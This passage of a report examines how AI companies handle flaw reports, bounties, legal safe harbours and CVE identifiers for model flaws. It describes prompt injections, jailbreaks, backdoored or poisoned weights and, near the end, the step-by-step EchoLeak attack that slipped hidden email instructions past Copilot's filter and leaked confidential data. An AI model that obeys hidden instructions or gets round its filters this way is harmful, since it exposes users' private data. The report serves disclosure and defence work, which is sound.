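The channel a company chooses for a report also implies how the flaw will be fixed. Google wants content reports to come through its products so that its AI safety teams can carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training", according to *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, which treats a forbidden answer as a training problem. A report of stolen data goes to security staff, who may look first at permissions and filters in the surrounding software. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software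 engineers receive ordinary bugs and data scientists receive AI bugs. They leave it to future research to find out which departments actually receive each kind.

A security report and a safety report can have the same cause. Suppose a model obeys instructions hidden in an email. An attacker might use this to steal the user's emails if the product can send messages, or to insult the reader if it only writes summaries. The security team would hear about the theft and the safety team about the insult, and the teams might not realise that both reports come from the same weakness.

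OpenAI's security and safety teams both sort incoming reports, and can move a report between their two programmes "depending on scope and ownership". A finder who chooses the wrong programme may still reach the right team.

An attack's name doesn't reliably show whether a company will accept a report of it. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending only content violations elsewhere, so SecurityWeek is too broad in listing prompt injection among Google's exclusions. Piao and colleagues found that vendors accept AI flaws most readily when policies describe them by the security property they breach. A finder should probably open a report with "an attacker can read another customer's files" and leave "prompt injection" for the technical details.

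### Reports that fit neither channel

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. The invented attack on the bookkeeping assistant Ledgerhand worked in 14 of 100 attempts, so it would not qualify if OpenAI made Ledgerhand. Yet an attacker who sent five invoices containing the injection would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. OpenAI's announcement does not say whether a researcher could report the five invoices as a single attack.

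When a company builds a product on another company's model, finders may not know which company to report a flaw to. Microsoft asks them to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but someone who has only used Copilot may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what Microsoft built around it. If the flaw is a jailbreak, OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes it, so the remaining option is Microsoft's unpaid category for content problems.

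Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files in the user's working directory without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run the altered files. In its security policy, Anthropic says this is the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on, not a vulnerability in Claude Code. In effect, Anthropic attributes the flaw to deployment and configuration. The decision is consistent with the CVE Program's treatment of well-documented settings that an authorised user chose. It would be harder to defend if users did not understand that other software could run the edited files.

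The same policy offers a flat $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for a vulnerability that a third party fixes with Anthropic coordinating. It offers the same amount for a report that leads only to a documentation warning. A finder may earn much less if the faulty component belongs to another party, even if the danger to Anthropic's users is the same.

In September 2025, Microsoft removed "Model Manipulation" as a category from the Copilot award table to match its severity classification. The classification now covers attacks that manipulate individual responses "without modifying the model itself" and attacks that extract information through the model. It has no category for poisoned training data, though Microsoft says it can classify unlisted flaws at its discretion. 0DIN lists poisoning under a class it rates High. Microsoft does not consider extracting a product's hidden instructions a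 vulnerability, while 0DIN rates it as Low.

Harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot giving a user dangerous medical advice, is even harder to classify because no account has been breached. OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours a missing permission check over a tendency the model learned in training, because finders can describe such a tendency but can seldom say how to fix it.

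### Why companies keep jailbreaks separate

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

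Google's staff also had trouble reproducing reported AI flaws, since some attacks work only occasionally. OpenAI argues, in a passage that Piao and colleagues quote, that problems with a model are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. The argument about a user's own session works well when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is much weaker when the chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon, because the potential victims are outside the conversation.

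OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown that a company can manage duplicates by defining its target narrowly. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked invited researchers for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests, and gives accepted participants a set of biological questions to test. It grades the answers for detail and accuracy, and its top award of $35,000 is higher than Google's maximum for any AI flaw. But someone who finds a reliable way to get advice on financial fraud, for example, would not qualify for either programme.

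Critics worry more about what happens to the reports than about the money. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses people who find flaws. They also found that many people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them. Anthropic gives one address for jailbreaks in its bounty policy and another on its page about voluntary commitments. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days but sets no deadline for jailbreaks sent by email.

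Piao and colleagues object more fundamentally that AI vendors are selling products they admit they can never fully fix. They compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents involving the same companies. Toxic content and false or misleading information accounted for 47% of the incidents, but few vendors accept reports about either. The true share may be lower, because the incident database relies heavily on the press, which is more likely to notice a chatbot's offensive answer than a data breach that a company quietly repaired. Even so, the vendors' public programmes neglect a common kind of complaint.

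A reporting channel can be useful even if researchers aren't paid. In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute backed public programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses, which are ways around the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They proposed adapting the methods of vulnerability disclosure, and advised developers to define the scope clearly, fix what their own reviews have found before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme would not in itself make a model safe.

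This proposal addresses the complaint about lost emails better than a larger bounty would. A company could group similar jailbreaks, tell each finder which group their report belongs to, and use the whole group to test the next version of the model. It would not have to decide who reported a jailbreak first or promise to stop every variant.

### What finders give up in return

Google describes its approach to publication as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice and pays only if finders give it time to fix the flaw, but it does not try to control what they publish. Anthropic's security bounty is stricter. Finders have a right to publish but must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation. They may report similar flaws to other companies at any time.

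Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved, or to give details of the safeguards. Secrecy is easier to justify when a jailbreak reveals information about biological weapons than when it exposes a customer database. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how well the safeguards worked, and may keep other developers from learning that they have the same weakness.

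### Legal risk and safe harbours

Testing a model without permission can put a researcher in breach of contract. Terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of these phrases deters people from looking for flaws. Running the same attack 100 times to measure its success rate could count as automatic collection. The company might close the researcher's account or, less likely, sue.

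Computer misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit access to a computer without authorisation. A company could argue that a researcher who broke its terms had no authorisation. US copyright law also restricts bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* (Cohen and Sherrets) says that HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one. HackerOne has also urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research.

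The same division between security and model behaviour makes that request necessary. Testing whether a chatbot leaks passwords is clearly security research, but testing whether it gives worse medical advice to women may not be, so researchers who do the latter may have less legal protection even though their work is no more intrusive.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) describes a standard version for AI, which HackerOne released in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to waive some restrictions in its terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party makes a legal claim over that work.

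Many companies had already promised not to take legal action against researchers. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, against 18% of those that did not. Microsoft applies one to its bounty programmes. Google's rules on prohibited uses of generative AI make exceptions for educational and scientific purposes, which helps researchers but does not rule out legal action.

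Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows its security policy, but it alone decides who qualifies. The promise covers research into "vulnerabilities", but the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak may not be protected. The promise also leaves unclear whether Anthropic could suspend the researcher's account.

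It is harder to tell which companies have adopted the AI version of HackerOne's safe harbour. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced it, and the field for it is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy. The disclosure programme that Anthropic closed that month had the older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research (Anthropic, 2026). HackerOne offers the AI version to its own customers, which may limit its reach among the largest developers. OpenAI uses a rival platform, Bugcrowd, for both its public bounties, and Google and Microsoft receive reports through their own websites.

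Even a company that adopts the AI version can authorise research only on systems it owns or controls. If Ledgerhand's maker adopted it, a finder could test the invoice attack on Ledgerhand with the maker's permission. The comparison test, which helped to show that the model was also susceptible, used Corvid's own API, so it would need permission from Corvid's developer.

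## Should a flaw in a model itself get a CVE identifier?

A company can accept a report, pay the finder and repair the flaw without anyone assigning a CVE identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities routinely assign identifiers to flaws in the software around a model, but the CVE Program has not decided how to handle flaws in the model itself. NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive CVE identifiers. OpenAI has ruled them out for jailbreaks, and some security companies think defenders are missing too much as a result.

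The answer matters in practice because many organisations decide what to patch by running tools that compare their software with the CVE list. These tools miss flaws that have no identifier.

### What the CVE rules cover

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more "weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes a vulnerability more broadly as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

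It is unclear how this applies to a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon. The jailbreak exposes nobody's data, alters no records and takes no system offline. It breaks the developer's rules on what the model may say, but those rules may or may not count as a "security policy".

The word "Product" is also open to interpretation. An older CVE Program glossary described a vulnerability as a flaw in a "software, firmware, hardware, or service component". A hosted chatbot is clearly a service, but a file of weights is harder to classify because it consists of numbers and does nothing until other software loads it.

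Several other rules affect models without mentioning them:

- If someone bypasses a detection technique that is inherently imperfect, a CNA should not normally call this a vulnerability. The exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented it.
- If someone has modified a product to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, a CNA may call this a vulnerability.
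- A CNA may recognise new vulnerabilities as technology and attitudes change. Sending data without encryption was once widely acceptable, for instance.
- If a CNA still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue.

The CVE Program's rule on detection used to be more favourable to people reporting jailbreaks. The 2024 version listed an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. If a developer advertised that its model blocked requests for malware, a bypass might have been eligible for a CVE identifier. The current version omits that example. CNAs could still consider a developer's claims, because the listed exceptions are only examples, but they have less support for doing so.

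The rule clearly covers an input filter that looks for forbidden requests, but less clearly covers a model trained to refuse them, since the model has no separate detector. A CNA could reasonably treat the two the same way, because both are meant to recognise forbidden requests and sometimes fail to.

### An early question from CERT/CC

Researchers at CERT/CC raised this question before chatbots were widely used. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), which presents work they published in 2020, considers what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. It distinguishes between assigning an identifier to a learning algorithm and to a "model object" (a particular trained model).

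Neither a learning algorithm nor a trained model fits the CVE system neatly. Spring and colleagues noted that CVE identifiers cover flaws in products and protocols, but not configuration errors or whole categories of vulnerability. An identifier for gradient descent would apply to nearly every modern classifier, so a hospital could not use it to tell a vulnerable product from a safe one. An identifier for a trained model could name one file and all its copies. But if every model is susceptible to some adversarial example, the CVE list could fill up with thousands of records that give users almost the same information.

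The researchers considered algorithms and model objects at six steps of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. The choice between the two matters a lot at the response step, because nobody can patch gradient descent, but the developer of a particular model can withdraw it or release another version.

### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

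NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in 2025, argues that identifiers should generally go to the surrounding software. The argument has four main steps:

1. A model is a file of parameters that a framework loads. The framework and the application provide the code that manages users' sessions, handles data and controls access, and the vulnerabilities are in that code.
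2. When someone proposes an identifier for a model, the problem usually belongs to one of three groups: a bug in a framework or application, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical behaviour such as memorising data.
3. Framework and application bugs should receive identifiers under the name of the affected software. Supply-chain problems call for other measures, such as checking where a file came from. Statistical behaviours fall outside the CVE definition, so application designers have to allow for them.
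4. CVE identifiers exist to track discrete weaknesses that someone can fix. An identifier that merely repeated that models are open to a known type of attack would not help anyone fix anything.

To decide individual cases, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

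It compares models to databases. In a blind SQL injection attack, an attacker sends a website crafted input that becomes part of a database query, and extracts secrets one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly, and the fault lies with the website's developers, who let user input become part of the query.

NVIDIA reasons the same way about attacks on models. If someone copies a model's behaviour by asking it enough questions, for instance, NVIDIA blames the application for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail, such as the raw scores for each possible next word. It also blames the framework when a model file runs malicious code on loading. CNAs already attribute flaws this way. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* lists a flaw of this kind from September 2026, CVE-2026-79721, under the framework MLflow.

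NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it releases its own models, and under this approach it would rarely have to issue identifiers for their behaviour. However, its serving software would remain fully covered. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, notes that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server have received ordinary CVE records.

### Is a jailbroken model working as designed?

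When deciding whether a model has a flaw, it makes more sense to compare its behaviour with what its developer intended than with its trained parameters. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware, a jailbreak makes the model fail at something the developer built it to do. NVIDIA says that a model under attack applies its parameters as trained. This is true, but so does a backdoored model, which NVIDIA accepts may deserve an identifier, and a program with a bug also follows its instructions exactly as written.

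Most jailbreaks would still fail NVIDIA's first question because they do not violate a security property, but other flaws can pass it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' letters and publishes the weights, believing it has removed all the names. A researcher then finds that certain opening words make the model complete real letters, including the names. The model has failed at its intended function and breached confidentiality.

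NVIDIA's remedies for leaked training data do not help much here. NVIDIA recommends monitoring queries, but anyone can download these weights and run them without any monitoring. It also recommends differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a model. Developers usually apply this by adding noise during training, which produces a different model and is hard to reconcile with the claim that the remedy belongs to the surrounding system.

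The database comparison has a similar limit. A web developer can send a database the query and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Developers have no equally reliable way to do this with a language model. Cisco similarly notes in a blog post that AI systems generally do not keep control and data separate.

The difference matters because the CVE Program uses a single identifier for the underlying problem when developers had no secure way to use the product they depended on.

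An email assistant has to pass strangers' messages to its model to summarise them. Its developer can prevent the assistant from sending private data to anyone, so NVIDIA is right to blame the application if a malicious email causes data theft. But the developer cannot guarantee an accurate summary. A hidden instruction might make the model leave out a warning from the user's bank, and restricting the assistant's permissions would not prevent that. A CNA might then have reason to look beyond the application. However, if all language models have this weakness, a single identifier for it would be close to the general statement that NVIDIA considers useless.

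### Does a retrained model count as a fix?

NVIDIA's second question is whether a flaw is specific to one model. A type of weakness can be common to many products, and each instance can still deserve its own identifier. Buffer overflows, for example, affect many programs, but a CVE record is still useful because it lists the versions that contain a particular overflow.

A record about a model could do the same. Suppose a data-extraction attack succeeds in 90% of attempts on version 3.1 of a model and in 1% of attempts on version 3.2. People running version 3.1 would benefit from knowing this. But a CVE record marks a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and none of these fits version 3.2 well. The CNA would probably have to mark that version as affected and explain the lower success rate in the description.

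NVIDIA's requirement that a weakness be fixable is stricter than the CVE Program's rules. Under those rules, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and the program only recommends that they list fixed versions. A retrained model could be listed as a fixed version under a new version number, even though retraining changes many weights at once and may leave some attacks working.

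If a fix is incomplete, the rules also let a CNA either assign a new identifier to the remaining weakness or keep using the old one. There is a precedent in ordinary software, where bypasses of LlamaIndex's filter for generated code received their own identifiers.

Two vulnerabilities generally need separate identifiers if each can be fixed without fixing the other. When a CNA is unsure, it should assign only one. Fifty rewordings of the same attack would therefore normally share an identifier if one round of training could stop them all. This would reduce duplicates, though only the developer may be able to do the training that would show which attacks belong together.

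Hosted models add a complication because a developer can change the weights without changing the model's name. A CVE record can identify a product by date as well as version, so it could give the period when the flaw was present. Outsiders would need the developer's help to establish when that period began and ended.

### Poisoned weights

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models that an attacker has poisoned during training. The resulting weights are a specific file that people can identify and avoid. But NVIDIA says only that such models "may warrant" CVE-level tracking, and thinks that checks on the origin and authenticity of data would often work better.

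The CVE Program gives CNAs similar discretion. They may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has turned it malicious, but they must not assign identifiers to general-purpose malicious code. A reputable model that an intruder has altered could therefore qualify, while one that a criminal built from scratch to cause harm probably would not, since it resembles ordinary malware.

Poisoned web pages are harder to classify. If a developer unknowingly trains on them, nobody has modified a finished product, but the resulting model may be just as dangerous. A CNA could apply the general definition of a vulnerability if it accepted that the weights were a product or part of one.

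There also seems to be little reason for the exception to depend on intent. Suppose a phrase reliably makes a coding model write insecure programs. An attacker may have planted this behaviour, or it may have come from odd training examples that nobody noticed. Users need the same warning in either case, and the finder may be unable to tell which happened. A better test would be whether other people can reproduce the behaviour and identify the affected weights.

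Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code must share an identifier, but the rules do not specify whether shared weights count as shared code. If they do, one identifier could cover a poisoned model and the models fine-tuned from it. Someone would still have to test the fine-tuned models, because further training may weaken or remove a backdoor.

### The CVE AI Working Group

The CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Keller. By December it had 30 members, although attendance varied. The *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record that the group had prepared a survey on what people considered "CVE-able" in AI. One board member said the program urgently needed guidelines, because outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of CVE for AI.

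The survey asked for general opinions and for specific cases in which respondents would assign an identifier. The answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The notes do not show how large the disagreement was or which cases caused it. The mixed answers suggest that the existing definition was not enough to produce consistent decisions. The group was also still working out how to distinguish between models, systems, architecture and parameters.

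The group published a blog post on 18 February 2025 and sought comments from CNAs and other AI groups (CVE Program, 2025). By October it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the draft covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, among other issues. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view but allows for exceptions. The board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. It also discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

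In April 2026, the CWE Program's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* still cited the February 2025 blog post on assigning identifiers for AI and listed no playbook among its references. The version of the CVE rules that took effect in August 2026 contains no separate test for flaws in models.

Two other CVE initiatives in 2026 address the use of AI to discover vulnerabilities, rather than flaws in the models themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that discover large numbers of vulnerabilities with their models. The other initiative was a forum in July, and the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes to the program.

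Keller says the working group reached an early conclusion that a prompt injection that merely gets past a detector would generally not qualify for an identifier, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functionality could. CNAs have assigned identifiers to cases of the second kind. The vulnerability database GCVE has a record of a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to copy a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The description names the affected versions of GitLab but not the model GitLab used.

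CNAs do not always agree on what counts as a security breach. A September 2026 record listed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a prompt injection in the product OpsTree REMS that lets a logged-in user read the chat assistant's hidden instructions. Its severity is 5.3 out of 10. Microsoft does not consider the same behaviour a vulnerability in its own AI systems.

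### OpenAI's policy on assigning identifiers

OpenAI is a CNA, so it usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in its products receives an identifier. Its assignment policy excludes flaws in a model's behaviour or content, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to its safety channels instead (OpenAI, 2025).

Under the policy, OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must take action to fix. It generally does not assign them to server-side problems. A flaw in distributed software must also be exploitable and important to qualify, and misconfigurations do not count.

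OpenAI's policy excludes a jailbreak of ChatGPT because it concerns the model's behaviour, and would probably exclude it anyway because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. The policy also excludes jailbreaks of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes, which people run on their own computers. It is less clear whether the policy covers a backdoor in those weights, because OpenAI does not explain whether weights count as distributed software or whether a backdoor counts as model behaviour.

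One practical argument against assigning CVE identifiers to server-side flaws is that customers have nothing to install once OpenAI has fixed its servers. But customers may still want to know whether someone could have read their data before the fix. According to the CVE Program's board notes from December 2024, Microsoft and Google publish CVE records for some cloud vulnerabilities that require no action from users. The CVE Program recommends an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company needs to act.

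OpenAI's decisions about public flaws are not final, because the supervising Root must decide when a CNA refuses to assign an identifier, even if the CNA announced its refusal in advance. OpenAI's written exclusion of jailbreaks appears to be such an advance refusal. A researcher who had published a jailbreak could therefore ask the Root to consider it, although the Root might well conclude that no vulnerability exists.

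If OpenAI refuses to assign an identifier to an unpublished flaw, the researcher's next step depends on the reason. If OpenAI says there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute process. If OpenAI accepts there is one but chooses not to assign an identifier, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs do not.

### The case for wider coverage

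Keller argues that without shared identifiers, reports of AI flaws are scattered across blogs, code repositories and companies' advisories. Security teams then struggle to recognise duplicates, compare severity or decide automatically what to fix first. Two researchers may describe the same poisoning technique in different terms, which makes it harder for others to write tools that detect it.

If a clinic has built three products on the hospital's published model weights, its scanning tool may recognise the framework that loads them and find no problem. An identifier for the weights would let the tool check for them, provided the clinic kept a list of the models it used. It would also let the hospital, the researcher and the clinic's suppliers confirm that they were discussing the same file.

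Security companies that support a larger list may benefit from it, because they sell tools that use it. Some favour a different solution. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* agrees that data poisoning and evasion fall outside the traditional scope of CVE. It concludes that vulnerability sharing needs modernising to connect existing systems with newer efforts to catalogue AI risks. A separate catalogue would avoid broadening the CVE definition, but its operators would face the same disagreement over what to include. AVID, for example, has stopped adding new "vulnerabilities" for that reason.

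The main practical objection to putting model flaws in the CVE list is that there are so many of them. The list is already growing quickly. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 new records for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If every working jailbreak received a record, people looking for flaws they could fix would have many more entries to ignore.

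CNAs could instead limit model identifiers to reproducible flaws in an identifiable version that either breach a security property or require users to act. This would include the flaw in the hospital's model, because clinics would have to replace the file themselves. It would exclude most jailbreaks of hosted chatbots, which breach no security property and require no action from customers. CNAs would still need to agree on how often an attack must succeed for a flaw to count as reproducible.

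### AI entries in CWE

Some of what people want to record about AI concerns types of weakness, which belong in CWE. As of version 4.20, released in April 2026, the CWE Program groups 17 of its 944 weaknesses under AI and machine learning. Thirteen are general software weaknesses, such as path traversal, and four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039 covers products that fail to detect or handle inputs altered to fool an automated recognition system.
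- CWE-1426 covers products that do not properly check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's input.
- CWE-1434 covers products that run a model with settings that produce too many errors or unexpected outputs.

These four CWE entries partly address NVIDIA's objection to repeating the same general fact for every model. CWE can describe adversarial inputs once, and CVE records can refer to that description when a particular product handles them badly. The entries also support NVIDIA's preferred attribution, because all four describe a mistake in a product that uses a model. None specifically covers poisoned training data or a model that reveals what it memorised.

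The CWE Program does not rule out weaknesses in models. It notes that CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or, as in machine learning, data. It also admits that common attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses they exploit. For instance, "prompt injection" is the name of an attack, and CWE-1427 is an attempt to name the mistake that makes it possible.

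### Five flaws under each position

In the table below, "wider coverage" means giving identifiers only to reproducible flaws that breach security or require users to act. OpenAI's column covers only its own products.

| Flaw | CVE rules | NVIDIA | OpenAI | Wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework runs malicious code when it loads a model file | Yes, for the framework | Yes, for the framework | Generally yes, if OpenAI distributes the framework and the flaw is important | Yes, for the framework |
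| A prompt injection makes an application leak a user's files | Yes, for the application | Yes, for the application | Generally yes in distributed software; generally no on OpenAI's servers | Yes, for the application |
| A jailbreak makes a model give forbidden instructions | Probably not, though "security policy" is open to interpretation | No | No | Usually not; possibly if users must replace published weights |
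| A model with public weights reveals private training data | Arguably yes, if weights count as a product | No, not for the model | Unclear | Yes, for the weights |
| An attacker has planted a backdoor in a downloadable model | Permitted, at the CNA's discretion | Possibly | Unclear | Yes, for the weights |

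## Who must act when the flaw lies between a model, a framework and an application?

A CVE identifier names a vulnerable product but does not require anyone to fix it. Many attacks on AI systems depend on one company's component, another company's product and a third party's settings, and each party can truthfully say the others could have prevented the harm. Companies have had this argument over model files that run code, a framework with no login check, assistants that read private data, and the software that connects agents to tools.

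### Model files that run code when loaded

PyTorch is one of the main machine-learning frameworks, and for years people usually saved its models with pickle, a general format for storing Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any Python function available on the computer. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that runs a system command. The command runs while the file is loading, and the model may work normally afterwards.

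Attackers won't leave malicious commands out of their model files, so the duty to act has to fall on someone else. Python's maintainers have long warned in their documentation that pickle is not secure and that people should load only data they trust. That advice is hard to follow when someone is comparing 20 models from strangers, because a model's description doesn't reveal what its file will do.

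The hosting site can scan files and mark those that contain suspicious instructions, as Hugging Face does, but scanners miss some malicious files. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner had not flagged. Their creators had used an unusual type of compression and deliberately broken the files partway through. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious command ran before the loading software reached the broken part and failed. Hugging Face removed the models, and the scanner's maintainers updated it.

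Changing the format works better. Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format whose files contain a text header (the name, shape and position of each block of numbers) followed by the numbers, so the software that loads a file has nothing in it to execute. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. But safetensors stores only the weights. Some models also come with their own Python code, which users of Hugging Face's main library can run only by turning on an option whose name, "trust_remote_code", warns them of the risk.

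The loading library can also block dangerous instructions. PyTorch's developers added a restricted mode in 2022 that accepts only weights and a short list of object types, but users had to switch it on. The developers made it the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. The change stopped some programs from loading older files, which probably explains much of the delay.

Three months later, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even in the restricted mode. People on those versions who had followed the official safety advice were still exposed until they updated to 2.6.

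TensorFlow's maintainers put more of the duty on users. They describe a model as a program and advise people to run untrusted models in a sandbox. The description is accurate, but under this approach every user has to build a protection that a safer format would provide for everyone.

CVE records usually attribute these flaws to the loading software, as with the MLflow flaw from September 2026. Responsibility has therefore shifted over several years from the person who opens the file to the people who maintain formats and libraries. Some responsibility remains with developers because they can still switch the protection off, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that some do.

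### Ray and the missing login check

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many computers, and the company Anyscale leads its development. Users send Ray a program through its job submission interface, and Ray runs it on the cluster. In the versions that researchers examined in 2023, the interface did not authenticate users, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run code.

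The researchers obtained five CVE identifiers for flaws in Ray. Anyscale said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had already fixed four of them, which it called bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It did not change the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, a missing login check. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Anyscale called this a design decision because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so whoever runs Ray has to keep strangers out. Anyscale still planned to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of defence.

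Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters for months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo also said that the dispute over the CVE record had kept the flaw out of many scanning tools' results. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes a later botnet that spread by itself from cluster to cluster, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000. Attackers could reach those servers but may have taken over far fewer. Even so, many operators had not followed the instructions in Anyscale's documentation.

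Ray 2.52.0, released in late 2025, let operators require a token (a secret that works like a password), but left this protection off by default. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE identifiers, treated the default as a new vulnerability and assigned it CVE-2025-34351. *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, published by VulnCheck, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

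NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* shows that VulnCheck withdrew the identifier in December 2025 at the request of the Root above it, which had found no valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". This is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's general rule that insecure defaults are vulnerabilities. However, the Root also said that the new identifier conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. VulnCheck would have had to withdraw a duplicate anyway, so the decision supports Anyscale's position less than it first appears to.

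The original record remains, with a "Disputed" label. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* includes Anyscale's statement that the report is irrelevant because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in another public database, still had the label after an update in August 2026.

A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakened the argument about controlled networks. If a developer ran Ray on a laptop and visited a malicious website, the site could use the developer's browser to send a job to Ray. A firewall would not necessarily prevent this, because the browser was behind it too. Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. In a later post about it, Anyscale said it was working to make token authentication the default but gave no date.

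Anyscale has not changed its view of who was responsible, but it has gradually done most of what its critics asked. Operators who run Ray should still turn on token authentication themselves.

### Assistants that read private data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's email, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about an attack on it, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

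1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential files that seem relevant.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential text into the web address of an image.
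4. Copilot should remove links to outside sites, but it fails to recognise this way of writing one.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. A rule limits which sites it can contact, but the request goes through an approved Microsoft service, which passes it on to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers, and announced it in June 2025. It said that customers didn't need to install anything and that it knew of none who had been affected.

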